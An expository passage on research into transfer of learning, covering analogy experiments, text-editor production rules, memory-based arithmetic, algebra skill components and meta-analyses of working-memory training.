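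In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, for what they thought was a test of recall. They then tried the radiation problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, without saying which one or how, and told the other 15 nothing. Eleven of the 12 found the solution, but only 3 of the 15 did. Two of those 3 gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling 32 and 34 of its 43 statements, so memory does not explain the difference.

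The last experiment used only one story and tested the same people before and after the hint. The table brings the main results together.

| What the students had | Students | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Story in front of them, with hint | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Three memorised stories, with hint | 12 | 92% |
| One memorised story, before the hint | 17 | 41% |
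| The same students, after the hint | 17 | 76% |
| An unrelated memorised story, with hint | 10 | 10% |

The bottom row is an important control because it shows that the hint did not give the answer away. The one successful student in that group had solved the problem before reading any story, and the hint to use a story about twins helped nobody. The hint worked only for people who already had something useful in memory.

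A test without a hint can miss much of the benefit of what people have learned. As a rough calculation, if 8 percent would have solved the problem without the stories, memorising three stories added 12 percentage points without a hint and 84 with one, so only a seventh of the possible benefit appeared unprompted. With one memorised story and a baseline of 10 percent, the gain was 31 points without a hint and 66 with one, so nearly half appeared unprompted. The groups were small, and the difference between the 20 percent who succeeded unprompted after three stories and the results with a single story could be chance.

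### How general the failure is

Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, a thesis at Purdue University, and again found that people with the hint did significantly better. Bauernschmidt compares the task to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something one intended to do, such as posting a letter on the way home. Both require a person to recall something at the right moment without being asked for it. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, describe a more general pattern in which people typically apply an earlier case well once they are reminded of it, but often fail to think of it in a new context.

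The failure is much less common when the two problems look alike. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and computer programming often use one worked example as a guide to another, while spontaneous transfer between different fields is much rarer. They also describe a way to increase spontaneous transfer, which Gick and Holyoak reported in a 1983 follow-up. People read two stories with the same underlying solution and described what the stories had in common, and those who described the principle better were more likely to transfer it. This gives Judd some support, since a principle stated apart from its first example seems easier to recall.

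Other experiments have found that people sometimes transfer a principle without a hint, or even without recognising the analogy. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people clues after they had got stuck on a puzzle, and compared each person's performance with their usual performance after irrelevant tasks. People improved after an analogous clue even though nobody had told them it was relevant. Gick and Holyoak had tried a similar order, in which 20 students struggled with the radiation problem before they read the fortress story, and found no advantage over reading the story first. Taatgen, in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, cites a 2011 experiment by Day and Goldstone in which people controlled a ball swinging between two elastic bands and then had to stabilise the population of a city. The first task helped with the second. Day and Goldstone thought that people had reused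 parts of their mental picture of the ball without drawing any explicit analogy.

### Monsters and globes

John Hayes and Herbert Simon had already used problems with exactly the same structure in 1977, which avoids the objection that an army and a ray have too little in common for the fortress story to be a fair test. They based their problems on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In their versions, three monsters of different sizes hold three globes of different sizes. In one, the monsters pass the globes to each other. In another, they keep their globes but shrink or expand them, under rules that make each monster equivalent to a disk and each size of globe equivalent to a peg.

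Three disks can be arranged on three pegs in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. There are also 27 ways for three monsters to hold three globes, or for three globes to take three sizes. The permitted moves correspond too, so anyone who can translate between the versions can turn a solution to one into a solution to another. Yet people took about twice as long on the version with changing sizes as on the one with moving globes. In later work with Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon found pairs of equivalent problems where one took up to 16 times as long as the other. Hayes and Simon also found little transfer between equivalent problems, according to the National Academies.

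That finding needs a qualification, because transfer can take several attempts to appear. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people solved a version of the puzzle with moving objects and then worked several times on a version with changing sizes. The training made no difference to their first attempt, but a benefit developed gradually and was clear by the third. A single test straight after training would have missed it, a limitation Thorndike and Woodworth had noticed in their own experiments. What people could explain afterwards had no simple relation to how well they performed.

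Several researchers, including Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, have also found more transfer from a harder version of a problem to an easier one than in the opposite direction. The two versions share the same structure whichever comes first, so shared structure alone can't explain this. Perhaps people who have struggled with the harder version are more likely to have learned the structure, while people can solve the easier one without learning it.

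### Absent or not retrieved

A person who fails a reworded test problem may lack the skill, or may have it but not think to use it. Novick and Holyoak (1991) separate the process into retrieving a relevant earlier problem, mapping its parts onto the new one, and learning something from the comparison. Researchers use the hint to study retrieval because it does that step for the solver. If success rises sharply with the hint, as it did from 20 to 92 percent, most of the people who failed without it had failed to retrieve the earlier problem.

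Failure with the hint is harder to interpret. About a quarter of the students who had memorised only the fortress story never found the converging-rays solution, even when told to use the story. They may not have understood the general's solution, or they may have understood it but been unable to apply it to the rays. One student in an earlier experiment saw only that the general had new information, and so thought the doctor might need some too.

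The hint must also be too weak to give away the method. Suppose a pupil who has learned percentages fails a question about diluting acid, then succeeds after a hint from the teacher. If the hint was "Think about last week's lesson", the pupil already had the skill. But a pupil told to "Work out 15 percent of the volume" may succeed without having learned much from the lesson. To check for this, the teacher can give the same hint to pupils who missed the lesson, as Gick and Holyoak did with the story about twins. The same problem arises when an AI model fails a reworded arithmetic problem. The programming model lost its whole gain when the story changed, but its score alone does not show whether it had never learned the underlying method or had learned it and failed to apply it.

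However, the score with the hint shouldn't be treated as the real one, because outside the laboratory there is usually nobody to point out which old lesson applies. The National Academies describe a 1987 proposal by Davida Charney and Lynne Reder that recognising when to use a procedure is part of the skill, and that people don't learn this part if their training always makes the right procedure obvious. By that account, a student who needs the hint has learned only part of the skill.

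### Whether the theory can still fail

These results don't contradict the cautious 1901 claim that transfer requires common elements, since people can know a common principle and not use it. They are harder to reconcile with the stronger 1906 version, in which the common elements also determine how much transfers. The 12 students with the hint and the 15 without it had memorised the same story, remembered it equally well and faced the same problem, but their results differed widely.

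A defender could answer that an element is something the learner uses in both tasks, so the two tasks had no common element for students who never thought of the fortress. But that makes the theory true by definition, which is the old charge of circularity. A better defence would also count as elements the cues that bring a principle to mind, such as the task's setting, wording or purpose. A military story and a medical problem share far fewer of these cues than two statistics exercises do. This version predicts that adding shared cues should increase transfer without a hint. But its supporters could still explain any result if they chose the principles and cues after seeing the scores, so the theory can be proved wrong only if they write down both before the test.

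## Learning a second text editor: counting shared rules in advance

Identical elements can't explain transfer if researchers infer them from that same transfer. In the 1980s the American psychologists Kevin Singley and John Anderson tried to answer this circularity objection by defining elements precisely enough to count them. They studied computer text editing, which consists of small decisions and keystrokes that a researcher can list almost completely.

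### If this, then that

Singley and Anderson's element was the production rule, an instruction to take a particular action whenever a condition holds. Psychologists use such rules to simulate thinking on a computer. The program checks its rules against its current goal, perceptual input and memory, then carries out a rule whose condition is met. In Anderson's theory, people often begin with facts they can put into words, such as a learner driver's "push in the clutch with the left foot", and practice turns these into rules that run automatically.

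One rule for correcting a manuscript might be "if you have finished a correction, then look for the next mark on the printed page". Someone who learns it with one editor can use it with any other. The rule "if you want to delete the current line, then press control-K" works in Emacs but not in two older editors, ED and EDT, where the command is `.d` in ED and `d` in EDT.

Singley and Anderson predicted transfer by writing a set of rules for each editor, finding the rules two editors shared, and weighting those rules by how often a person would use them. In the invented example below, someone who knows one editor is about to learn another.

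| Rule in the new editor | Uses in ten corrections | Same rule in the old editor? |
|---|---|---|
| If you have finished a correction, look for the next mark on the page | 10 | Yes |
| If the mark is on another line, make reaching that line your goal | 10 | Yes |
| If your goal is a lower line, press control-N | 28 | No |
| If your goal is to delete a line, press control-K | 2 | No |

Half the rules are shared, but they account for only 20 of the 50 uses, so the predicted transfer is 40 percent. If a beginner needs 100 seconds per correction in the new editor and direct practice would cut that to 50, the person who switches should need 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 80 seconds. The prediction depends heavily on how often each rule is used. If control-N had also moved the cursor down in the old editor, 48 of the 50 uses would be shared and the prediction would be 96 percent.

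Production rules also predict that practice in reading something need not help with writing it, because each rule runs in one direction, from condition to action. The National Academies describe two studies from the late 1980s of people learning the programming language LISP. Practice in working out what some functions do helped people work out others but not write them, and practice in writing functions did not help people work out what functions do. Both activities use the same facts about the language, so someone counting shared facts would have expected more transfer.

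### From line editors to Emacs

In an experiment published in 1985, Singley and Anderson studied students at a secretarial school who could type well but had never used a text editor. The students worked for three hours a day on six days, using printed pages with 18 lines of text and six marked corrections. Each correction changed a single character, a word, a longer string or a whole line.

ED and EDT are line editors, which show one line of text at a time and require a typed command to change it. In ED, s/is/was/p replaces "is" with "was" in the current line. Emacs is a screen editor, which shows a page of text and lets the user move a cursor to the place that needs editing. One group used Emacs on all six days. Two groups spent four days on one of the line editors and then two on Emacs. Two others spent two days on each line editor, in opposite orders, and then two on Emacs. A sixth group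 served as a control for typing.

To measure transfer, Singley and Anderson used a formula that the psychologist George Katona had introduced in 1940:

transfer = (first-day time − time after switching) ÷ (first-day time − time after the same number of days on one editor)

On their first day, beginners with ED took 115 seconds per correction. On the third day, people who had switched to ED after two days of EDT took 46 seconds, and people who had used ED all along took 44. The transfer is (115 − 46) ÷ (115 − 44) = 69/71, or 97 percent. This calculation uses Katona's formula, which divides by the gain that direct practice on the new task would have produced, whereas the transfer ratio used so far divides by the gain on the trained material. With Katona's formula, both gains are in seconds per correction with the same editor, which avoids comparing points on tests of different difficulty. A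 developer could do the same with language models by fine-tuning one copy of a model on mathematics and another on physics for the same length of time, then dividing the first copy's gain in physics by the second's.

Singley and Anderson used pauses between keystrokes to separate typing from planning, and found that most of the improvement was in planning. For each of the two stages of a correction, the table shows the transfer in planning time and the transfer predicted from shared rules. The last column shows predictions from a later model by Taatgen, a cognitive scientist at the University of Groningen.

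| Stage | Switch | People | Shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| Getting to the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Getting to the line | Line editor to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Changing the line | Line editor to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

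(A figure above 100 percent means that people who switched did slightly better than people who had used the editor all along, presumably by chance.)

The shared rules predicted the order of the results well. Transfer was greatest for changing a line in another line editor, smaller for getting to the line, and smallest for the move to Emacs. But the predicted amounts were too low in all six cases, by 14 to 35 points. The predictions were worst for Emacs, averaging 33 percent across two cases when actual transfer averaged about 62 percent, nearly twice as much.

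In 1989 Singley and Anderson published a model with 107 rules, some of which applied to all three editors, some to two and some to only one. The National Academies wrote that the data strongly supported the model's predictions. For the 1985 rules, at least, the data strongly supported the predicted order of transfer but not the predicted amounts.

Still, the failure helps answer the objection that the theory is circular, because a circular theory could not have made a prediction that was wrong by 29 points. Singley and Anderson based their rules on an analysis of text editing that other researchers had published in 1983, which limited their freedom to fit the rules to their own results. Other groups also used rules to predict training time. David Kieras and Susan Bovair found in 1986 that the number of new rules in an extended procedure predicted how much longer people took to learn it. *Transfer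 between text editors* (1987) reports a successful test of predictions from production rules, using two screen editors that differed only in whether the user first gave the command or first chose the text to change.

The observed transfer to Emacs is somewhat uncertain. Sessions had a fixed length, so people who spent four days on a slow line editor made far fewer corrections than people who used Emacs throughout. With equal numbers of corrections, the transfer might have been higher, which would increase the shortfall. People also switched between line editors on the third day but to Emacs on the fifth, so those comparisons differed in timing as well as in the editors used.

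### Breaking the rules into smaller pieces

Taatgen argued in 2013 that production rules are too large. To delete a line in any of the three editors, a person has to see that the mark calls for a deletion, check that it is time to decide what to do, issue a command and go on to the next stage. Only the keystroke differs between editors, but if it is part of the rule, each editor has a separate rule, and it isn't clear whether Singley and Anderson's method should count the three as identical.

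His remedy was to separate the keystroke from the rest. In his model, a skill consists of primitive elements that either compare two pieces of information or copy one from one place in the mind to another. None of them refers to text, keys or anything else specific. For example, suppose a person must press the ring finger on seeing the letter C. One element checks that there is something to see, another copies what is there into a request to memory, and a third copies the answer to the hand. The same steps would work for a different letter and finger, because "C" and "ring finger" are contents that pass through them.

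The model has about 1,700 such elements from the start, so two tasks need to share more than a single element for transfer to occur. The model learns by joining elements that repeatedly follow one another into larger units, which makes a task faster. Many of these units contain no specific content, so the model can reuse them in a task with the same steps. With very long practice, it also forms rules tied to one task, which don't help elsewhere.

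Taatgen illustrates this with counting. To count from 2 to 5, the model stores the 2, outputs it, retrieves the next number from memory, checks whether that number is 5 and, if not, repeats the process. It can answer "Is a canary an animal?" similarly, moving from canary to bird and from bird to animal until it reaches the category in the question. After learning to count, the model needs only one more learning step to master the start of the second task. On this theory, far transfer occurs when two tasks with different contents require the same sequence of steps. Taatgen also simulated experiments in which practice in switching between tasks or holding things in memory improved performance on quite different tests, though psychologists dispute whether such training works.

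For text editing, the smaller elements improve the fit. Taatgen's predictions miss the six results by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 20 for the shared rules, and his two predictions for Emacs average 62 percent, the same as the data. Counting only shared rules left out the partial overlap between finding a line in Emacs and finding one in a line editor. In Emacs the user can see where the cursor is, while in ED or EDT the user has to keep track of the current line mentally, but in all three the user has to compare the current line with the one to correct.

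Part of that success deserves less credit than a successful forecast would, because Taatgen built his model 28 years after the results appeared. He wrote the steps for each editor by hand, covered only half the types of correction and assumed that people remembered their instructions perfectly. Two tasks with the same steps in a different order share fewer units, so Taatgen had the program rearrange the steps of each new task to maximise the overlap with what it had already learned, reasoning that people also reuse as much as they can. This spares the modeller one arbitrary choice, but it also raises the predicted transfer.

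### How small an element can be

In the invented example, the predicted transfer depends on the size of the elements. Suppose we split "if your goal is a lower line, press control-N" into a general rule, "press the key for moving down", and a specific fact, "that key is control-N". We do the same for control-K. Both general rules are now shared with the old editor, and only the facts are new. The ten corrections now involve 50 uses of shared rules and 30 uses of new facts, so the predicted transfer rises from 40 percent to 50/80, or 62.5 percent, although the editors and the person are the same.

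A researcher who knew that the true figure was about 60 percent could therefore reach it by choosing where to divide the tasks into elements. Smaller elements also turn up in more tasks. If an element can be as small as "compare two things", checking a bank statement shares an element with choosing a melon, and the theory no longer rules out transfer between any two tasks. Similarly, a chess program and a payroll program run on the same small set of machine instructions, but nobody would expect improving one to help the other.

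Taatgen's theory partly avoids this problem because it attributes transfer to learned combinations of elements rather than to the elements. There are more than 800 million possible combinations of three, so two unrelated tasks need not share many useful ones. The theory also makes the falsifiable prediction that the percentage of transfer should decline as training continues. When Taatgen trained the model on ED for one to four blocks of 240 corrections, it transferred proportionately less to the other editors after longer training. In 1994, Anderson and a colleague had found a similar decline in people practising a reasoning task.

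Choosing large, specific elements instead also has a drawback. In Anderson's earlier theory, varied practice broadened a rule's conditions so that it applied to new cases. The National Academies found little evidence that this happens when the new cases are very different from the old ones. People seemed to need an explicit generalisation, either taught or discovered themselves. A theorist who writes only narrow rules therefore predicts hardly any far transfer, while writing broad rules from the start assumes that learners have already made the generalisation.

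### When practice stays with the item

Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp's 1991 experiment with sums such as B + 3 = E is almost the reverse of the editor experiment. Counting forward through the alphabet is the same procedure for every letter, so anyone who listed its rules would have predicted nearly complete transfer from the ten practised letters to ten new ones, but there was hardly any.

Logan's explanation is that people had stopped using the procedure. In his theory, each solved problem leaves its own memory, and when a problem returns, the answer comes from either counting or recalling one of these memories, whichever finishes first. The more memories there are, the sooner the fastest one tends to be recalled, until counting almost never finishes first. Logan and Klapp's participants solved nearly 6,000 sums made from only 40 combinations of letter and digit, so each combination came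 up about 150 times. By the end, an extra step added less than half of the 115 milliseconds per letter that people needed just to recite the alphabet, so they can hardly have been counting. In another experiment, Logan and Klapp tested new sums that combined practised letters with new digits, and each extra step added as much time as it did in sums with new letters.

The result depends on how long people practise. After only six repetitions of each sum, while they are still mostly counting, people do answer some new sums faster. For example, practising B + 5, which means counting through C, D, E, F and G, helps with B + 3, which uses the first part of the same sequence. These shared steps produce transfer only as long as people keep counting.

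Ordinary multiplication seems to end up in a similar state. Rickard and Bourne (1996) proposed that after extended practice people store 4 × 7 and 7 × 6 as separate memories, and that they also store 4 × 7 = ? separately from 4 × ? = 28. But they expected a change in layout, such as writing the numbers one above the other, to make no difference. So a change that looks trivial may leave the element intact or replace it, depending on what the learner has stored.

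Singley and Anderson's method therefore also requires checking which rules learners actually use, since these may differ from the rules sufficient to do the task. Response times showed the difference here because counting takes longer for larger digits and remembering does not. Scores alone would not have shown it, since both methods give the right answer.

### Components against faculties

Educational software now provides much more data for comparing the two old theories than a laboratory can collect. *Testing Theories of Transfer Using Error Rate Learning Curves* (Koedinger, Yudelson and Pavlik, 2016) turned both theories into statistical models and applied them to eight datasets from students using such software. The faculty model represents broad transfer, in which practice strengthens a general ability, while the component model represents narrower transfer, in which practice helps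 only with later problems that require the same components.

A component model starts from a table of the components each problem requires. A component may be a fact, a procedure or anything else a student has to learn, and people usually write the table by hand. In one common version, each earlier opportunity to practise a required component adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a correct answer (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Suppose a student with a 50 percent chance of solving a problem on circles (log-odds of 0) then solves ten problems on triangles. If each triangle problem adds 0.1, a faculty model for geometry raises the log-odds to 1, or a 73 percent chance. A component model raises the chance if the two kinds of problem share a component, and otherwise leaves it at 50 percent.

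The researchers judged the models by how well they predicted student answers that had not been used to fit them. This protects against a version of the circularity objection. A model with many components can be adjusted after the fact to fit almost any set of answers, but adjusting it to chance patterns will make its predictions for other answers worse. Across the eight datasets, the component models both predicted and explained the answers better than the faculty models did.

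Koedinger and colleagues also compared strong and weak versions of the models. In the strong versions, the same components explain which problems are hard and where practice transfers. The weak versions give each problem its own difficulty. That tended to improve predictions for new students but made them worse for new problems, probably because a problem's own difficulty can't be estimated before anyone has answered it. Predicting performance on new problems is the harder test of a theory of transfer.

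This is good evidence against a faculty that strengthens evenly with any practice. But educational software usually teaches one subject, so we can learn little from the datasets about whether studying algebra makes people better at history. The comparison also does not rule out a component that many tasks share.

### A skill that teachers would not have listed

The most direct answer to the circularity objection is to find an element in one kind of data and use it to predict another kind. Koedinger and McLaughlin (2016) did this with algebra problems in *Closing the Loop with Quantitative Cognitive Task Analysis*. In one problem, a teacher has 62 girls and f fewer boys than girls, and students have to write an expression for the total, which is 62 + 62 − f. Most people would expect students to prepare by practising the two parts as separate stories, one with the answer 62 + b for the total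 and the other with 62 − f for the number of boys.

Earlier results suggested that the stories were not the main difficulty. Students could often calculate the total when given a number for f, even if they could not write the expression. They also wrote correct expressions for one-step stories 62 percent of the time, but for two-step stories only 40 percent of the time. Koedinger and McLaughlin inferred that students lacked a hidden skill, putting one expression inside another. If so, students should benefit more from exercises without a story, such as "Substitute 62 − f for b in 62 + b."

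Over four school years, 711 students aged about 11 to 14 practised either substitution or one-step stories, assigned at random. The substitution group did better on the two-step stories, but the effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Students in the upper half on a preliminary test got 52 percent of answers right after substitution practice and 44 percent after one-step stories. In the lower half, the figures were 24 and 20 percent. The smaller difference in the lower half fits the theory, because students who can't yet write 62 − f have no expression to substitute.

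Koedinger and McLaughlin then predicted more specifically that substitution practice should help only with problems that require the hidden skill. To find these problems, they multiplied the success rates on each problem's two parts and compared the product with the success rate on the whole problem. For the problem about the teacher, the product is 0.75 × 0.70, or 53 percent, but only 13 percent of students got the whole expression right, so putting the parts together must be hard. For a problem with the answer 5h − 7, the product is 56 percent and the actual rate was 72 percent, so there is no sign of a hidden skill.

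Six of the eight problems showed such a gap, and substitution practice raised scores on them by an average of 8 percentage points, although it did not help on one of the six. Scores on the two problems without a gap rose by an average of 4 points, which combines a loss of 6 on the 5h − 7 problem with a gain of 14 on one whose answer was 5 × 12 × c. The difference between the two groups of problems was clearer among the 353 students who scored at or above the middle of the preliminary test, for whom practice did not help on either problem without a gap. This is still weak evidence because there were only two such problems.

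Multiplying the success rates may also have put the 5 × 12 × c problem in the wrong group. It assumes that success on one part is unrelated to success on the other, but students who manage one are probably more likely to manage both. The success rates on the parts were 71 and 74 percent, so up to 71 percent of students might have been able to do both, well above the 52 percent who wrote the whole expression. The problem could then require the hidden skill after all, which would explain its gain. The 5h − 7 problem doesn't have this ambiguity, because at most 66 percent of students could do both of its parts, yet 72 percent solved it.

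## Working-memory training: gains that stay close to the practised task

Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, seems to play a part in almost everything from mental arithmetic to following a long sentence. If practice could enlarge it, the benefit should spread widely even under Thorndike's theory, because so many tasks would share the improved element. Companies sell computer programs on that promise, and psychologists have tested it in many experiments.

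### The n-back task and Raven's matrices

Many of these programs use the n-back task, in which a person hears a series of letters and responds whenever a letter matches the one n places earlier. Suppose the letters are K, T, K, R, M, R, R and n is 2. The person should respond to the second K and the second R, but not to the last R, because the letter two places before it is M. If n is 3, the last R is the only match. In the dual version, a square appears in one of eight positions along with each letter, and the person tracks both series at once. The program raises n when the person does well and lowers it when they do badly, so the task stays hard.

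Raven's Progressive Matrices is a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. Each item shows a grid of abstract shapes with one missing, and the person works out the pattern and picks the missing shape from a set of options. Unlike n-back, the test has no briefly shown items and no letters to remember, so a gain on Raven's after n-back practice would count as far transfer, though the two tasks are still close on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions of place, time and purpose.

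Psychologists had reason to expect such a gain. Working-memory capacity and fluid intelligence share about half their variance, so people who do well on tests of one tend to do well on tests of the other. But Thorndike and Woodworth had already pointed out that a correlation proves little about transfer. Because about half the variance is not shared, working memory could improve without any effect on reasoning.

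### A promising result and an attempt to repeat it

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that working-memory training does transfer to fluid intelligence. Healthy young adults practised the dual n-back task for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and each group had an untrained comparison group. The trained groups improved more on intelligence tests than the untrained groups, and more practice brought larger gains. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training explained 7 percent of the variance in the final intelligence scores.

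Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013), in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, pointed out that this was really four small studies, with as few as seven people in a group. The 8-day group took Raven's, while the other three groups took a similar test called BOMAT, two with a 10-minute limit and one with a 20-minute limit. The test and the time allowed therefore varied along with the amount of practice. Taken separately, the 8-day and 12-day studies showed no significant transfer.

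In a larger 2010 follow-up, 25 people who practised the dual task gained 0.98 standard deviations on Raven's, compared with 0.10 in an untrained group. On BOMAT they gained 0.49, but the untrained group gained 0.29, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the comparison group, the whole 0.49 would have looked like transfer. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports the same problem on Raven's and several other tests, where scores rose in every group, including one that had no training.

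But comparing trained people with an untrained group does not control for the effort and expectations that come with weeks of demanding training. Redick and colleagues therefore used two comparison groups. Over 20 sessions, 24 people practised the dual n-back task and 29 practised a visual search task, which also got harder as they improved. Another 20 had no training. Visual search served as a placebo because earlier studies had found it unrelated to working-memory capacity. Everyone took 17 tests before, halfway through and after the training period.

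Both trained groups improved at what they practised, and 22 of the 24 n-back trainees reached a higher n in the last session than in the first. On the 17 tests, neither group improved more than the untrained people. People's own impressions are evidently a poor measure of transfer, because 10 of 23 n-back trainees said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with 5 of 49 people in the other groups. One wrote of "better short term memory when doing tasks".

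The study had weaknesses. Three of the reasoning tests had only five or six items, and many people got nearly all of them right before training. The samples were large enough to detect a medium or large effect, such as the 0.68 standard deviations that Redick and colleagues cite for the 2008 experiment, but not necessarily a much smaller one. A second experiment, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, had the same outcome with a different placebo task. The gains on the practised tasks lasted at least six months but did not spread to any other test.

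### Adding up the studies

To look for a small effect, researchers have to combine many experiments. They usually express each result as an effect size:

effect size = (trained group's gain − control group's gain) ÷ standard deviation of the scores before training

If the trained group gains 2.0 points on a test, the control group gains 1.4 and the standard deviation is 3, the effect size is 0.2. That would be 3 points on an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15.

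*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of existing meta-analyses. It covers 332 samples and 21,968 people, and it has three models. The first estimates near transfer from working-memory training to memory tests, and the second estimates far transfer from the same training to tests of reasoning, language, speed and the like. The third adds studies of far transfer from video games, music lessons, chess and exergames (games that combine mental and physical exercise). The table gives the average effect size in each model, first for all the studies and then with two corrections.

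| Model | Samples | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, memory tests | 99 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, other tests | 119 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All types of training, other tests | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The active-controls column includes only studies whose control group did something engaging and mentally demanding. Sala and colleagues did not count watching videos or filling in questionnaires as such activities.

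Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. In a simple comparison of two groups of 20 people, a typical size in this field, the difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, small published studies will report large effects whatever the true effect is. One way to correct for this is to look at how effect sizes change with the precision of the studies. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.3 find an average effect of 0.3, and studies with a standard error of 0.1 find an average effect of 0.1. A line through these two points reaches zero at a standard error of zero, so the predicted effect in a perfectly precise study is zero.

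Sala and colleagues had several such methods to choose from, and when the evidence for a real effect was weak, they generally used the estimate closest to zero. For music training with active controls, for example, they used −0.02, although the corrected estimates were mostly between −0.10 and −0.20. This makes the corrected results look more uniform than they are, but it hardly affects the main conclusion. When they pooled all the far-transfer studies with active controls without correcting for publication bias, the average effect was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07 (about one IQ point).

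### How near is near transfer?

*Working memory training in typically developing children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) combined 41 studies with 2,375 children and found small to medium gains on memory tasks, with larger gains on tasks more similar to the training. On tests of intelligence, mathematics and language, the effect in studies with active controls was 0.001 standard deviations. The standard error was 0.055, so a true benefit of a tenth of a standard deviation remains possible.

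Thorndike would have expected this pattern, and the evidence for it comes from far more people than he tested in his own experiments. But similarity between tasks is harder to judge than it seems. Two of the tests that Redick and colleagues gave were span tasks, which are working-memory tests in which people had to recall the positions of squares or the last few letters of a series. Many people would count improvement on these tests after n-back practice as near transfer, but the n-back trainees did not improve on either one.

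Span tasks and n-back tasks may share little besides the name "working memory". In a span task, a person has to remember a whole list and recall it in order. In the n-back task, they only have to recognise a match, but must keep discarding old letters as new ones arrive. Scores on the two correlate weakly. Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues found in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence* that practice on span tasks does help with other span tasks, even when the material to remember is different.

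The near-transfer effect of 0.19 could therefore come from trainees learning ways to handle a certain kind of task, without any growth in their capacity. The person who reached the highest level in the n-back experiment, matching items 10 places back, reported grouping the items in threes and picturing each letter inside its square. Neither strategy would help with Raven's. But people who reached only low levels reported similar strategies, so the strategies alone do not explain who improved.

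Sala and colleagues also doubted that training had increased working-memory capacity. They argued that a larger capacity should make people better at reasoning and school subjects, and that trained people did not improve at either. The argument holds only if greater capacity improves reasoning. If both depend on something else, such as attention, training might increase capacity without improving reasoning.

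### Several tests of one ability

Researchers need to know whether training has improved an ability or only the score on one test of it. A score on Raven's depends on reasoning, but also on familiarity with grids of shapes, sleep and lucky guesses. Suppose someone learns a trick that raises their Raven's score by 0.5 standard deviations but doesn't help on four other reasoning tests. A study that used only Raven's would report a gain in intelligence of 0.5 standard deviations, while the average gain over all five tests would be 0.1.

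A latent variable is an ability that a statistical model infers from what several tests have in common. With such a model, unlike with an average, researchers can attribute a gain on one test to that test alone. A real gain in the ability should also be larger on the tests most closely related to it. In the study by Redick and colleagues, scores on the two Raven's tests correlated at about 0.7 with a general factor of intelligence, while scores on two tests of rapid comparison correlated at about 0.2. If training had raised intelligence, the Raven's scores should have risen most and the comparison scores least. Redick and colleagues based this written prediction on earlier research, so a gain on only one or two scattered tests could not have counted as success.

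*Working memory training won't make you more intelligent* (Young, 2022) describes a two-year study of 225 German pupils, aged about 14 at the start, that measured intelligence as a latent variable. The pupils took tests of working memory and intelligence at the beginning and end. About half of them also practised three kinds of working-memory task for an hour every two weeks, 40 hours in all, to meet the objection that earlier training had been too short. They became much better than the control group at all three tasks and showed signs of a more general improvement in working memory, but their intelligence did not improve.

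This doesn't show that working memory can grow without any benefit to reasoning, because the pupils had practised versions of the same three tasks that the researchers used to measure working memory. Skills useful in all three could look like a general improvement. A stricter test would have included working-memory tasks that nobody had practised. Guye and von Bastian (2017) used such tasks in a study of 142 adults aged 65 to 80. They found no improvement in working memory or fluid intelligence after 25 training sessions, compared with a group that had practised visual search.

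### Arguments that transfer is still possible

Some researchers think these averages obscure real benefits. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training*, a review of the field, argues that researchers should start from a theory of which mental processes a program changes and which tests require them, and should study why some people respond better than others. Taatgen's account, in which far transfer depends on shared sequences of steps, is one such theory. A program designed around it might succeed where n-back practice failed, and averages of existing programs can't rule that out.

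Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, replied that if some programs worked and others did not, results would vary by more than chance. For far transfer, results hardly vary. Even before any correction, the average effects ranged only from 0.04 for video games in older adults to 0.19 for music, a spread that sampling error can explain. They also argued that if the average effect is zero and some people benefit, training must make others worse at reasoning, which seems unlikely. Finding that people who improved most at the n-back task also improved most on Raven's is not enough to show that training helped them, since both gains could reflect motivation or a bad day at the first test.

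Researchers also disagree about whether the choice of control group matters. A meta-analysis by Au and colleagues found that it hardly does. As summarised in *Eye-Tracking Training Improves Inhibitory Control in Children with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, effects were only 0.030 larger in studies with untrained controls than in studies with active ones. In studies that had both kinds of group, the difference between them (0.058) was not statistically significant. Tsai et al. likewise doubt that placebo effects explain transfer, because comparisons of the two kinds of control have given inconsistent results.

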